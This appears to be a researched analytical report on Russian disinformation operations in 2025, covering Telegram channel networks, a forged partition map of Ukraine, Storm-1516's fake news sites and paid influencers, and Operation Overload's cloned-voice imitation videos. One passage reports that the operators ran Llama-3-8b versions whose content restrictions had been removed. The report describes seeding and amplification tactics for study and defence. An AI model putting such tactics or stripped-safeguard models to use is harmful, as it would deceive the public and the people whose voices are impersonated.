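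Between 15 and 17 November, an explosive device destroyed a section of the railway track from Warsaw towards Ukraine, and a train carrying 475 people had to brake sharply because of damage elsewhere on the line. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament on 18 November that the suspects were two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence. *Poland says Ukrainians working for Russia behind rail blast* (Bahgat, 2025) reports that they had fled to Belarus.

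Readers of Polish and readers of Russian then got different explanations. Poland's digital ministry found that Polish posts on X and Telegram blamed Ukraine, with slogans such as "Ukrainian terrorist attack on Poland", according to Polskie Radio's *Polish government warns of Russian disinformation over railway sabotage probe* (2025). The ministry saw signs that pro-Russian accounts were trying to coordinate, or at least hurrying to join in, and said domestic networks were also spreading the claims.

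Russian-language Telegram channels blamed the rail sabotage in Poland on "Polish partisans" who were tired of the war, while others suggested that Germany had done it in revenge for the explosion of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. Polskie Radio's *Russian outlets push 'Polish partisans' narrative after rail sabotage, report says* (2025) quotes the researcher Jakub Olchowski, who argues that openly pro-Russian messages would not work in Poland but anti-Ukrainian ones do. The two suspects were Ukrainian, which made it easier to turn the story against Ukraine. The Russian site ura.ru reported that Poland had blamed Ukraine, but the Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake pointed out that Polish officials had blamed Moscow for recruiting the two men.

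Korybko (2025), in *Poland's Railroad Sabotage Incident Is Highly Suspicious*, argued that the attack might be a false flag, partly because "Russian spies" had recently warned of a simulated attack on Polish infrastructure. That warning was the SVR's September statement, which had offered no evidence but now seemed to be a prediction that had come true.

The CCD and the Institute for the Study of War could also claim to have been right, but the sabotage does not prove that the SVR knew in advance. The SVR had described Russians and Belarusians who would get caught and confess, whereas the actual suspects were Ukrainians who escaped. It also issued so many warnings in 2025, about embassies, ships, a nuclear plant and infrastructure, that a real incident was likely to resemble one of them eventually. Sympathetic commentators can cite that one and ignore the others.

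### The anonymous channels on Telegram

Tusk told Zelensky on 19 November that Telegram had been used both to organize the sabotage and to launch a disinformation campaign about it, according to the President of Ukraine's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy Discussed Investigation into Sabotage on the Polish Railway* (2025).

Russian channels reach Ukrainians mainly through Telegram. Ukraine largely blocks the websites of Russian state media, but their Telegram channels remain available. The joint report cites a 2025 Ipsos study in which 62% of Ukrainians treated Telegram as a source of news. But few Ukrainians trust official Russian sources, so state channels mostly supply claims, which anonymous channels rewrite for Ukrainian readers.

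The best-known of these are Rezident ("resident", a term for a spy stationed abroad), Legitimnyy ("legitimate"), Kartel ("cartel") and Spletnitsa ("gossip"). They publish supposed inside information about Ukrainian politics and discredit the country's leaders and foreign partners. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has linked all four to the 85th Main Special Service Centre of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The EEAS and the CCD accept the link and class the channels as state-linked. However, the SBU is an agency of a country at war with Russia, and the joint report cites its announcement without adding other evidence.

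Other channels are linked to public figures. Drugaya Ukraina ("Another Ukraine") is associated with Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian former Ukrainian politician. The joint report classes the channels of the commentators Oleksii Arestovych, Diana Panchenko and Anatolii Sharii as state-aligned, with no established tie to Russia. These channels can reach people who would not read TASS, because the criticism seems to come from fellow Ukrainians.

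A network called Na samom dele ("In fact") presents its channels as local news services for Kharkiv, Zaporizhzhia, Kherson and other regions, much as Portal Kombat's ZOV sites do. Analysts connected it to InfoDefense, a pro-Russian translation network, because channels in both networks gave readers the same contact bot.

Small accounts do much of the spreading on Telegram. On 17 August 2025, the channel Mash posted what it said were hacked Ukrainian files showing that 1.7 million soldiers were dead or missing. Zelensky had put the number killed at 46,000 that month, and even the higher outside estimates were far below 1.7 million. RIA Novosti then published a statement from the supposed hackers. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) found at least 712 accounts sharing the claim. None sent more than nine messages, and about 450 had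 fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Together, the messages received more than 11 million views in under a week, although one person can account for many views.

### The forged map of a divided Ukraine

Claims can also travel the other way, from a covert or semi-official channel up to state media and politicians. The forged French military map that the EEAS reproduces in its fourth report took this route in September 2025.

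On 4 September, the "Coalition of the Willing", a group of Ukraine's allies led by Britain and France, met in Paris. Twenty-six countries pledged to contribute to a force that would deploy after a ceasefire. Five days later, Mash posted a map that supposedly came from the French military's internal network. Mash credited KillNet, the hacking group it had also credited for the casualty files. The map divided Ukraine into zones, giving France mineral deposits in the Zhytomyr, Kharkiv and Sumy regions, Britain the transport hubs, and Poland and Romania the land along their borders.

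The forgers made mistakes that a French officer would be unlikely to make. *Russian disinformation falsely claims Coalition of the Willing plans to 'occupy' Ukraine* (Jones, 2025) reports that they wrote "Biélarus" for Belarus, misspelt General Thierry Burkhard's name and left out an article in the title, which French officials called a typical error of native Russian speakers. StopFake adds that the forgers used Russian forms of city names, such as Kharkov and Nikolaev, and showed Crimea as Russian territory, which no official French map does.

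Accounts differ about where the story began. DFRLab traces it to L'Antidiplomatico, a fringe Italian website, while Jones and StopFake name Mash, and Jones gives a date. The Russian outlet Ukraina.ru also credited Mash, according to a text reproduced in Veridica's *WAR PROPAGANDA*, so Mash probably published the story first. The Italian website still gave later publishers a Western source to cite. Sputnik's Serbian edition cited it on 11 September, according to the Western Balkans Combatting Disinformation Center's *Media* (2025).

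RT and the Russian newspaper Kommersant also covered the claim, which had probably started on a Russian Telegram channel. DFRLab counted at least 477 messages promoting it, with more than five million views, before interest faded after about a week. In October, Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, said in a speech that Western states planned to divide Ukraine. Vesti, a Russian state-funded outlet, reported the speech and referred to the Italian article.

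Orbán named no source, so nobody can show that he got the idea from the map. The idea dates back to at least 2022, when the head of the SVR, Sergey Naryshkin, claimed that Poland intended to take its "historical territories" in Ukraine.

The CCD calls this use of maps "mapaganda". Besides partition plans, it includes maps that move the front line or exaggerate Russian gains. Maps look authoritative, and people can take them in at a glance. In a more local example, a Telegram post used a map to claim that the chairman of an association of Polish-language teachers had distributed materials showing the Ukrainian region of Volyn as part of Poland.

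### Edited screenshots, borrowed quotations and the limited role of AI

These forgeries do not require AI. In November 2025, Russian Telegram channels accused Ukrainian soldiers of sexual violence and cited a screenshot from a local news site, The Sumy Post, as proof. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reported that somebody had replaced the headline of a real article. Ukrinform's *Military commandant of Kursk region Eduard Moskaliov 'fled' to France* reports that forgers mirrored a photo of a restaurant in Nice and edited it with graphics software to make it look as if a Ukrainian general had fled to France.

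Quoting people out of context takes even less effort. When the head of the French army, General Pierre Schill, gave an interview about his priorities for the next two years, Russian outlets presented it as proof that France was preparing for combat against Russia. Detector Media's *Russian propagandists fabricated a fake about a war with France* shows how they distorted the interview. The words in such a story may be genuine, so a reader who looks up the quotation may find it and conclude that the rest is true.

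War on Fakes, an imitation fact-checking project run by the EU-sanctioned Timofey Vasiliev, takes real statements and "debunks" them with false or manipulated information. After Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, spoke about Ukraine's accession during a meeting with the EU's enlargement commissioner, War on Fakes used his remarks to argue that Ukraine could only join through corruption. The US Department of Justice seized the project's English-language domain in 2024. War on Fakes now publishes mostly in Russian and depends on other channels to reach foreign readers.

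AI appears mainly at the later stages, when somebody repackages or translates a claim. Jones found that the partition story had become an AI-generated video in the style of a news report, but only after the forged map was already circulating. The joint report found AI largely in operations by information manipulation sets such as Operation Overload, and much less in official channels. The fourth EEAS report says that operators use AI to translate and rephrase texts, but its example of other sites laundering a state broadcaster's articles is Chinese. The report does not say whether people or software translate TASS's articles for Sputnik Africa.

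The clearest case of automated translation on Telegram is UKR Leaks, a group of channels linked to Vasily Prozorov, a former SBU officer who sides with Russia. Its posts appear first in Russian, then as near-identical machine translations in English, French, German and other languages. Russian diplomatic accounts have quoted them. InfoDefense also translates posts, but it uses volunteers. Even UKR Leaks is only modest evidence of new technology, because ordinary translation software could produce such posts years before today's language models.

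## Storm-1516: fabricated news sites, staged videos and paid influencers

Storm-1516 spreads many of the same claims about Ukraine as Russian state channels, but its operators hide where the claims come from. They invent witnesses, create fake newspapers and pay influencers to post. In their first known story, from August 2023, a supposed Egyptian journalist called Mohammed al-Alawi claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a five-million-dollar property in an Egyptian seaside resort. That December they published a sequel, in which al-Alawi's supposed brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering al-Alawi. Egyptian newspapers ran the story, probably for money, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it.

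The fullest account of Storm-1516 is a report by VIGINUM, which its parent body, the SGDSN, released in May 2025. It covers 77 operations up to 5 March 2025, 35 of which targeted Ukraine, its leaders or people close to them. VIGINUM thinks the operators' main aim is to discredit the Ukrainian government, most likely to get Western countries to suspend their aid to Ukraine. Fourteen of the stories claimed that Zelensky and his circle had spent the aid on luxuries, such as two yachts, a casino in Cyprus and a car that had belonged to Hitler.

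Researchers at Clemson University in the United States identified the operation in December 2023, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516*. Microsoft gave it the name Storm-1516, then renamed it Neva Flood in March 2025. The operation is also called CopyCop and False Façade, but VIGINUM uses those names only for the network of fake websites, which it considers one part of Storm-1516. Other Russian operations also use the network.

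### One story from start to finish: Zelensky's supposed French bank

On 5 March 2025, the operators published a claim that Zelensky had bought Milleis, a French bank. They had already claimed that he owned a hotel in Courchevel (25 November 2024) and a house on the Caribbean island of Saint-Barthélemy (7 January 2025). These stories exploit the fact that Zelensky's name appears in the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of documents about offshore companies.

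The operators then used a French-speaking man as a witness. He posed as a reporter for a non-existent outlet, investigating Zelensky's assets in France. VIGINUM recognised him from two earlier operations. He had gone to Courchevel for the hotel story, and in May 2024 he had interviewed people in Paris about a bridge the city was supposedly renaming after the Red Army.

The operators fabricate further evidence for some stories. For the Courchevel story, they set up a hotel website, which the French analysts traced to the same internet addresses as a fake newspaper called the Seattle Tribune. For another, they forged an invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti that Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska, had supposedly bought during an official visit to France.

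The operators then publish the video somewhere that does not look Russian. In 45 of the 77 operations they used a throwaway account, often on YouTube or X and in the name of a whistleblower or journalist. In at least 18 they used a CopyCop website or account. Since March 2024 they have increasingly used other people's accounts. The Saint-Barthélemy story first appeared on @gaulliste_92, an X account that VIGINUM links with high confidence to Project Lakhta. The Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin founded this covert organisation, better known as the Internet Research Agency, in 2013.

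The analysts do not document every later step for the bank story, but they describe the usual route. In at least half of the operations, a real news outlet, most often in Africa or the Middle East, publishes an article about the video. CopyCop sites cite the article and embed the video. Within hours, a stable group of pro-Russian influencers shares the story in several languages. The group includes Chay Bowes, an Irish-born journalist who lives in Russia and used to work for RT. A few days later, the Telegram channel @golosmordora usually posts the story in Russian and a few other accounts follow, so the Russian fabrication reaches readers in that language as news from abroad.

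VIGINUM gives no view count for the bank story, but a more recent story spread quickly. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) reports that the operators used a real reporter's name and photo on a falsified news site to accuse Macron of links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They had prepared 91 earlier fake articles under the reporter's name to make him look like a regular contributor. A pro-Russian account reposted the story, and accounts that VIGINUM believes were paid spread it further. It had more than a million views by the time the site went offline later that day.

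### What AI contributes

The operators use AI mainly to fake people and to fill websites. They have used generated voices and faces since at least February 2024. Before that, their witnesses tended to hide their faces, which made them less convincing. In an October 2024 video, a man who gave his name as Matthew Metro accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. Metro is a real former student of the school where Walz taught, and the operators probably generated the video from photos of him. The video got more than five million views on X in under 24 hours.

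But people still do much of the acting. VIGINUM estimates that in more than half of the operations, the operators recruited someone to record a voice, play a witness or appear in a staged scene. A supposed Cartier employee in New York, who claimed that Zelenska had spent over a million dollars in the shop, was apparently a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The speakers in a "leaked" phone call between Zelensky and his wife used surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that Zelensky speaks. Other videos were made less carefully, with supposedly French or American witnesses reading a script in a strong Eastern European accent. According to the EEAS, the operators also filmed on location in 2025, including at polling stations for stories about the Moldovan election.

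Most of the text on the fake news sites is taken from real outlets and rewritten by a language model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) explains that this text makes a site look like a working newspaper, with sections on entertainment and technology, when a visitor follows a link to a fabricated story. The operators register sites in batches and leave them dormant or let them fill up with AI-written articles until they need one for such a story.

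On 29 January 2025 the operators registered 35 sites aimed at Americans. By September, only six had carried an original fabrication or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were still republishing rewritten news.

Recorded Future also found that the operators probably run their own language models. It identified two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b whose content restrictions somebody had removed. Anyone can download Llama 3, and this version is small enough to run on a single server. An AI company can close the account of a customer who uses its models for propaganda, but it can't switch off a model on the customer's own machine. Llama-3-8b was old and weak by 2025, but rewriting a news article doesn't require a strong model.

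The models also make it easy to add languages. In July 2025, the operators launched websites for Truefact, a fictional fact-checking organisation, in languages that included Turkish, Swahili and Ukrainian, none of which they had used before. The Turkish and Ukrainian sites still had the website template's placeholder title, "The World Times".

*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025), a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, compared articles that one linked site published before and after it adopted generative AI. With AI, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

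This is good evidence that AI lets a propaganda site publish more without becoming less convincing. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the site gained money or staff at the same time, which would explain some of the growth. The survey measured how people react to an article in front of them, but very few people may ever open one. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that the network's new AI-written articles had received little or no amplification on social media. It judged that people had probably written the targeted stories on the new French and American sites.

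### What the 453 websites say about the size of the operation

The EEAS reports that in 2025 Storm-1516 almost doubled its output and its operators created five networks of websites, with 453 sites for German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. Most pose as news outlets. Others copy real media, and a few imitate political campaigns or government services.

Other investigators have different totals. VIGINUM had linked 293 sites to the network by 25 March 2025, some dating back to 2017. Recorded Future counted over 300 new sites in 2025 by September, including 94 aimed at Germany. But VIGINUM found that the operators registered more than a hundred German sites between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, so some of the 94 probably date from 2024.

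The number of fabricated stories is a better measure of activity than the number of websites, since a website costs little and most of these never carry such a story. VIGINUM's list contains 44 operations for 2024, or 3.7 a month, and 12 for the first nine weeks of 2025, or almost six a month. This increase of more than half is reasonably consistent with the near doubling the EEAS reports, although Germany's election in February 2025 probably raised the early 2025 figure.

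Storm-1516's output is still small. The scale on the EEAS's monthly chart of it ends at 16 items, while the scale for Operation Overload's imitation videos goes up to 140. Storm-1516 puts more work into each story and relies on other people to spread it.

### The paid outlets and influencers

In December 2024, the operators claimed that Germany had agreed to take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. The story first appeared on Tuko, a Kenyan news site, labelled "sponsored". Another outlet, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish an article on the subject. VIGINUM found at least seven cases in which a story was labelled as sponsored or placed in a section for sponsored content.

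Influencers can cost even less. The person behind @AlphaFox78, an American account on X, admitted receiving $100 to post a video that falsely showed Haitians voting illegally in the 2024 US election. The money came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian influencer who has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022. Boikov had paid the account about ten times, at first for memes and later for political posts.

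According to the EEAS, the operators used to rely on Telegram channels to amplify their stories, but in 2025 they turned increasingly to a network of contracted influencers. The EEAS does not name the influencers or describe their contracts. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, a report on the Moldovan election, adds that anonymous "news" accounts and parody or fan accounts help launch the stories.

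For most of these accounts, there is no public proof of payment. Investigators infer it from the timing of posts and from how consistently the accounts share each new story. On 10 May 2025, for instance, a fabricated story accused European leaders of using drugs. Arda Büyükkaya, of the cybersecurity company EclecticIQ, links two X accounts that spread it, @Zlatti_71 and @MyLordBebo, to Storm-1516 with high confidence. His assessment relies partly on overlaps with accounts that VIGINUM had listed days earlier, so it is not fully independent of VIGINUM's work. It also does not establish that anyone paid the two accounts, and some people share stories that embarrass Zelensky or Macron without being paid.

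### Whether the stories reach real people

The EEAS contradicts itself about how effective Storm-1516 is. In the chapter on AI, it writes that the AI-generated videos of Storm-1516 and Operation Overload have little impact because average viewers can easily recognise them as inauthentic. Later, it calls Storm-1516 the only manipulation set able to generate organic engagement and enter genuine public debates. It also gives the "average" reach of Storm-1516's content as 5,000 to 4 million views, which is a range rather than an average.

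The more likely explanation is that view counts vary enormously. If most items get a few thousand views and a handful get millions, a typical item has little impact, but the operation as a whole can still break into public debate. The EEAS doesn't publish the median view count or the number of items with over a million views, either of which would show whether this is right. Part of the explanation may also be that the first passage covers only AI videos, while many of Storm-1516's stories rely on actors or forged documents. However, the Walz video was probably AI-generated and still had millions of views.

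The EEAS also does not explain how it separates organic engagement from paid engagement. When an influencer posts a video for $100, the followers who watch it are real people, but they see it because somebody paid for the post. If they then choose to share it, those shares are organic.

Independent evidence mostly supports the EEAS's second judgement. Recorded Future found that the network's targeted stories regularly get high organic engagement. VIGINUM reports that the posts spreading a story on X often total millions of views, and sometimes tens of millions, but says the stories' real effect on public debate is hard to estimate.

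Researchers at Clemson found that the story about the murdered Egyptian journalist appeared in 35% of all X posts containing the word "Zelensky" in the 48 hours after its release. During a debate about whether to keep funding Ukraine, members of the US Congress repeated the false claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. A fabrication from an anonymous account had reached people who were deciding on the aid. Those who repeated it may already have opposed the aid, so this does not show that the story changed anyone's vote.

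The largest estimate comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) estimate that 30 false claims about France and Germany reached hundreds of millions of viewers. Even 200 million would average over six million per claim, more than the EEAS's maximum for a single item. The figure is probably this high because NewsGuard adds together the views of all posts that repeat a claim, which would make the number of individual viewers much lower.

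### Newer targets in Europe and Armenia

Huet and colleagues say the operators changed strategy over the year to February 2026. As the United States cut its financial support for Ukraine almost to nothing, they increasingly attacked Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose countries were making up for some of the loss. The change was already visible in VIGINUM's list, where only four of the twelve stories from early 2025 are about Ukraine and most of the others are about Germany or France.

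Armenia became another major target. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns against the country since spring 2025, with stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. That is more than the 35 operations VIGINUM counted against Ukraine over a somewhat longer period, but the two teams may count campaigns differently.

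The operators still target Ukraine. The Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516* cites a NewsGuard analysis in which the operation overtook RT and Sputnik in 2025 as a source of false claims about the war. Ukraine may account for a smaller share of a larger output. The attacks on Macron and Merz also serve the original aim, since a French or German leader in political trouble at home will find it harder to pay for Ukraine's defence.

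### Dougan and the Foundation to Battle Injustice

The clearest evidence about who is involved concerns John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the CopyCop sites, which developed around websites he openly claimed as his own. One of them, infosindependants.fr, is the fake French news site that first published the Red Army bridge story. It shared an internet address with falconeye.tech, where Dougan promoted his professional services.

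Recorded Future considers it very likely that he operates the sites, and found one of the Truefact sites on a server in Russia that also hosts his personal projects. Both teams noticed the same burst of new sites in May 2024. VIGINUM counted at least 84 on 10 May alone, and Recorded Future counted 120 between 10 and 12 May.

The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025 for running a network of fake websites. That month Russia gave him a medal for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

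Storm-1516 also has links to the organisations that Prigozhin left behind when he died in August 2023, the same month it appeared. He had founded the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021, supposedly to document human rights violations in Western countries. Many of the influencers who share almost every Storm-1516 story belong or contribute to the foundation or its offshoot, the BRICS Journalists Association. The foundation also publishes some of its "investigations" on CopyCop sites. The EEAS found that the contracted influencers consistently promote the foundation's content, and that the foundation attacks many of the same leaders as Storm-1516, including Ukraine's.

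Microsoft suggested in 2024 that veterans of the Internet Research Agency might be running Storm-1516 from St Petersburg. VIGINUM could not confirm all of this but found two cases of close coordination between Storm-1516 and Project Lakhta. In one, on 30 October 2023, Storm-1516 released a video of a supposed Algerian volunteer in Ukraine's Azov battalion. The story publicised a fake Azov recruitment site for France, which Project Lakhta had registered ten days earlier.

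### The evidence for Russian military intelligence

The case that the GRU directs the operation relies more on intelligence sources. In October 2024, the Washington Post reported on documents from a European intelligence service that named Yury Khoroshenky as the person who financed and coordinated the work. Khoroshenky is an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, which is known for sabotage and attempted assassinations. According to the documents, he began paying Dougan in April 2022 and met regularly with him and Valery Korovin, who heads the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The GRU also helped Dougan obtain a server for generating texts and deepfakes. The US Treasury sanctioned Korovin and the think tank in December 2024.

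VIGINUM tried to check this and found a conference programme from October 2022 that listed a Yury Khoroshyovsky, reportedly an alias of Khoroshenky's, as the think tank's deputy director. Dougan and Korovin took part in the same conference. Leaked personal data also contained a Yury Khoroshenky with the same patronymic, whose address was the GRU's headquarters. But VIGINUM wrote in May 2025 that it could not confirm that he or his unit was directly involved in running Storm-1516.

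The accusations became firmer in 2026. The Ukrainian Week summarises a Bloomberg investigation, according to which Unit 29155 paid for the network's servers and the AI tools behind its videos, while Khoroshenky coordinated its work with the hacker group Ember Bear. Bloomberg relied on research by Ukrainian intelligence, which has a clear interest in the outcome. VIGINUM had apparently also changed its mind by then, since *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* cites it as saying that the GRU runs the campaign.

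### Why the EEAS still does not attribute it

Without waiting for proof about the GRU, the French Foreign Ministry described Storm-1516 as created by Russia for its information war in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the same day as VIGINUM's report. Ten months later, the EEAS still called Storm-1516 "non-attributed" but Russia-aligned, in the same report that lists Dougan among the people the EU has sanctioned for information manipulation.

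The EEAS gives no reason, but the two positions are compatible. The EU can sanction Dougan for running fake websites without deciding who gives him orders. The best evidence about those orders comes from intelligence documents that the public can't examine, whereas the EEAS bases its report on open sources. The Foundation to Battle Injustice and media linked to Russian intelligence services also publish on CopyCop sites, so tracing a site to Dougan does not establish who commissioned a particular story on it.

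Politics may also be an obstacle. France can accuse Russia on its own authority, while the EEAS works for 27 governments, which must agree unanimously on every sanctions listing.

The label probably lowers Russia's share in the headline figures, because the EEAS would presumably count an incident as unattributed if it involved only Storm-1516's own accounts and websites.

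## Operation Overload: cloned voices and imitation news videos

Operation Overload produces far more videos than Storm-1516 but puts less work into each one. Storm-1516 surrounds each of its stories with invented witnesses and paid outlets, while Operation Overload's operators take the logo of a real broadcaster, university or police force, attach a false claim to it and post the result from fake accounts. They also email journalists and fact-checkers to ask them to verify the fakes.

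The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech first documented the operation in June 2024 and named it for the burden these requests create. It is also called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll. Microsoft tracks it as Storm-1679 and published findings in 2024 on its attacks on the Paris Olympics and the US presidential election, according to Recorded Future (2024).

### How the operators make a video

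In *Stolen voices* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, examined 135 items that the operation posted on X between January and March 2025. The items contained the names, logos or voices of 81 organisations and people connected with them. More than three quarters of the organisations were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies.

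Most of the videos imitate news reports. The operators put an outlet's logo on a clip that contains a false claim. They used the logos of 28 outlets. The logo of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle appeared most often, in 15 videos, followed by those of the BBC, Sky News and the French magazine Le Point.

About 40% of the videos also impersonate a particular person. The operators find apparently genuine footage of an academic, reporter or police officer on social media and add AI-generated speech in that person's voice. Voice-cloning software can use recordings of someone speaking to read out any text in a similar voice. A filmed lecture can therefore supply both the pictures and the voice sample, and the operators only have to write the words.

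The operators cloned the voices of academics about four times as often as those of people from other sectors. ISD suggests this is because viewers regard academics as authorities but generally don't recognise them. Viewers who have never heard a professor speak can't notice that the cloned voice is slightly wrong. The operators made academics appear to praise terrorists, criticise vaccines and attack politicians, which could expose the academics to threats or trouble at work.

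Older videos relied more on anonymous synthetic narrators. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) describes clips with FBI, CBS and MSNBC branding from the last two days of the 2024 US election campaign. One contained a recording, possibly AI-generated, in which FBI director Christopher Wray supposedly told a radio station that voter fraud had overwhelmed the bureau. The video's narrator, in a stiff, artificial voice, blamed "miscreants" for spoiling more than 1,200 ballots.

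Operation Overload's use of cloned voices did not grow steadily through 2025, although the EEAS presents the move from generic voices to cloned ones as a main development of that year. ISD's second study, *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), covers April to June. The share of posts on X that impersonated individuals fell by 30 percentage points to 7%, while the share that impersonated media organisations rose from 50% to 70%. The share of posts in English rose from 69% to 96%. ISD thinks the operators wanted to work faster and more simply. Adding a logo and a synthetic narrator takes less effort than finding a suitable expert and imitating their voice.

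### AI-generated images and how investigators recognise them

The operators also forge still images. In the first quarter of 2025 they made fake headlines attributed to at least eight news outlets, and pictures of pro-Russian graffiti in the United States and Europe. One picture shows Zelensky painted on a wall in California, tearing apart the word "USAID", the name of the American foreign aid agency. The graffiti may not exist, but the picture gives the impression that local people oppose helping Ukraine.

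Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that analyses disinformation, studied material that the operators had sent it. In *AI-powered propaganda operation Overload*, its analysts describe using automatic labelling to help sort the images. They judged around 83% of all the media they had received to be manipulated, and AI-generated images were the largest subcategory. The collection is a good sample of what the operators send to fact-checkers, but the operators may choose different material for the public. The share is also an estimate, because automatic detectors make mistakes.

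ISD links accounts to the operation by looking for several signs together, including the account's creation date, videos that combine stolen logos with AI voiceovers, images that contain QR codes or puzzle pieces, and interactions with suspected bots. An AI voiceover alone would be weak evidence, since many ordinary accounts use one. These signs don't show which AI program the operators used.

### Ukrainian refugees and the Polish presidential campaign

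The EEAS names Overload among the sources of false claims of terrorism and other crimes by Ukrainian refugees during Poland's 2025 presidential campaign. The claims fitted a wider Russian effort that exploited hostility to refugees during the campaign and then spread warnings of terrorist attacks on polling day.

In one post that ISD collected in the first quarter, which it does not tie to Poland, the operators impersonated a law enforcement agency and invented accusations against Ukrainian refugees. Other items from the same months accused refugees in EU countries of arson, theft, harassment and cruelty to animals. People expect to hear about crime from the police, so the police branding makes an accusation look like the result of an investigation.

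The operators impersonated security services in a similar way before the German election in February 2025. They issued false terror warnings in the names of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad, and claimed that the German police were unprepared. One post told people that voting was "not worth dying for" unless they chose the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland.

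Accounts differ on how hard the operators tried in Poland. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (The Washington Post, May 2025) reported that they had turned some of their attention to elections in Germany, Poland and other European countries. *Operation Overload*, the third report on the subject by CheckFirst and Reset Tech, also lists Poland among the latest targets. But ISD found only minimal attempts to influence discussion of the Polish vote.

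The disagreement may arise because ISD left out Telegram, where the EEAS says the operation concentrates its material in Eastern European languages. ISD's sample from the first quarter contains posts in ten languages, including Indonesian and Japanese, but none in Polish, although Poland was one of the ten countries targeted. A campaign meant for Polish voters would probably have been more visible on Telegram.

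The EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation warn that content portraying Ukrainian refugees as a threat could incite violence against them. This could happen even if the content reaches a small audience, since a few hostile readers would be enough.

### Seeders, amplifiers and the choice of platform

The EEAS describes two groups of fake accounts on X and Bluesky. "Seeder" accounts publish a video as an original post, and "amplifier" accounts then reshare it. The original post stays up if a platform removes an amplifier, and the amplifiers can reshare the same video from another seeder if the platform removes the first.

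The timing of the reshares often reveals coordination. ISD identified two apparent bot networks on X. In one, all the accounts reposted a video within the same minute. In the other, a single account reposted it each minute for hours, which looks slightly more natural but is still far too regular for real people.

On Bluesky, the operators pose as members of the media. ISD found no bots there in the second quarter, and the posts averaged less than one like each. In late May 2025 the operators also started using TikTok. By the end of June, ISD had found more than 60 accounts there, over half of which were supposedly run by people working for Euronews. Many had professional-looking headshots, apparently made with AI.

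Sources disagree about how central Telegram is to the operation. CheckFirst and Reset Tech call it the main distribution hub. The EEAS says the operators used Telegram noticeably more in 2025 but still rely mainly on coordinated accounts on X. ISD excluded Telegram from its analysis because much of the content there seemed aimed at Russian speakers rather than people abroad. On that view, some of the videos serve as domestic propaganda, since a fake BBC report that few British people see can still persuade a Russian that the BBC criticises Ukraine.

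Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* found no evidence that Operation Overload coordinates with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and neither network promoted the other's content. Storm-1516's influencers, by contrast, regularly promote the foundation.

### A bot network with Russian and Chinese customers

The EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X that boosted both Overload and Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned operation that spreads government messages and attacks dissidents. This was unusual because outside accounts rarely promote either operation's content. The EEAS infers that somebody gives the network a list of posts to boost, and that different customers can hire it.

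In November 2024, DFRLab noticed that bots that reposted Overload's videos about the US election had also promoted a deepfake of the Philippine president taking drugs. Australian researchers attributed the deepfake to a covert Chinese campaign. DFRLab thought the overlap might indicate tacit cooperation between Russian and Chinese actors, but it had no evidence that the two governments were coordinating.

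DFRLab's other observations fit a commercial explanation better. Most of the accounts' posts promoted cryptocurrency schemes, and the network reposted Chinese-language advertisements for services that sell fake engagement. A business that sells reposts would have more reason to advertise such services than a government network would. ISD saw the same mixture of cryptocurrency and pro-China posts in early 2025. ISD also cites VIGINUM's finding that Overload appears to buy X accounts from the company WebMasterMarket.

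These observations may concern a single network or several similar ones, and no investigator has published a contract or payment that would prove the sale. But if the EEAS is right, bots that promote two operations are poor evidence that the same people run both, or even that their operators know about each other. Closing one supplier could then disrupt several operations at once, although they could presumably hire another.

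### What the figures show about targets

The EEAS estimates that the operation produced more than 700 videos in 2025, an average of about two a day, with a peak of 20 in one day. The operators prepared months ahead for large events such as the Moldovan election and reacted to breaking news within 24 to 48 hours.

The other investigators counted different things over different periods:

| | Period | Sample | Main targets |
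|---|---|---|---|
| CheckFirst and Reset Tech | From September 2024 into 2025 | Nearly 600 unique fakes on four platforms and more than 700 emails | Ukraine, France and Germany, later Poland and Moldova |
| ISD, first study | January to March 2025 | 135 items on X | Germany, France and Ukraine |
| ISD, second study | April to June 2025 | About 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok | Moldova and Ukraine |
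| EEAS | All of 2025 | More than 700 videos | Moldova and Armenia |

These totals can't be added together because the same fake may appear in several of them. CheckFirst and Reset Tech also counted images, while the EEAS figure covers only videos.

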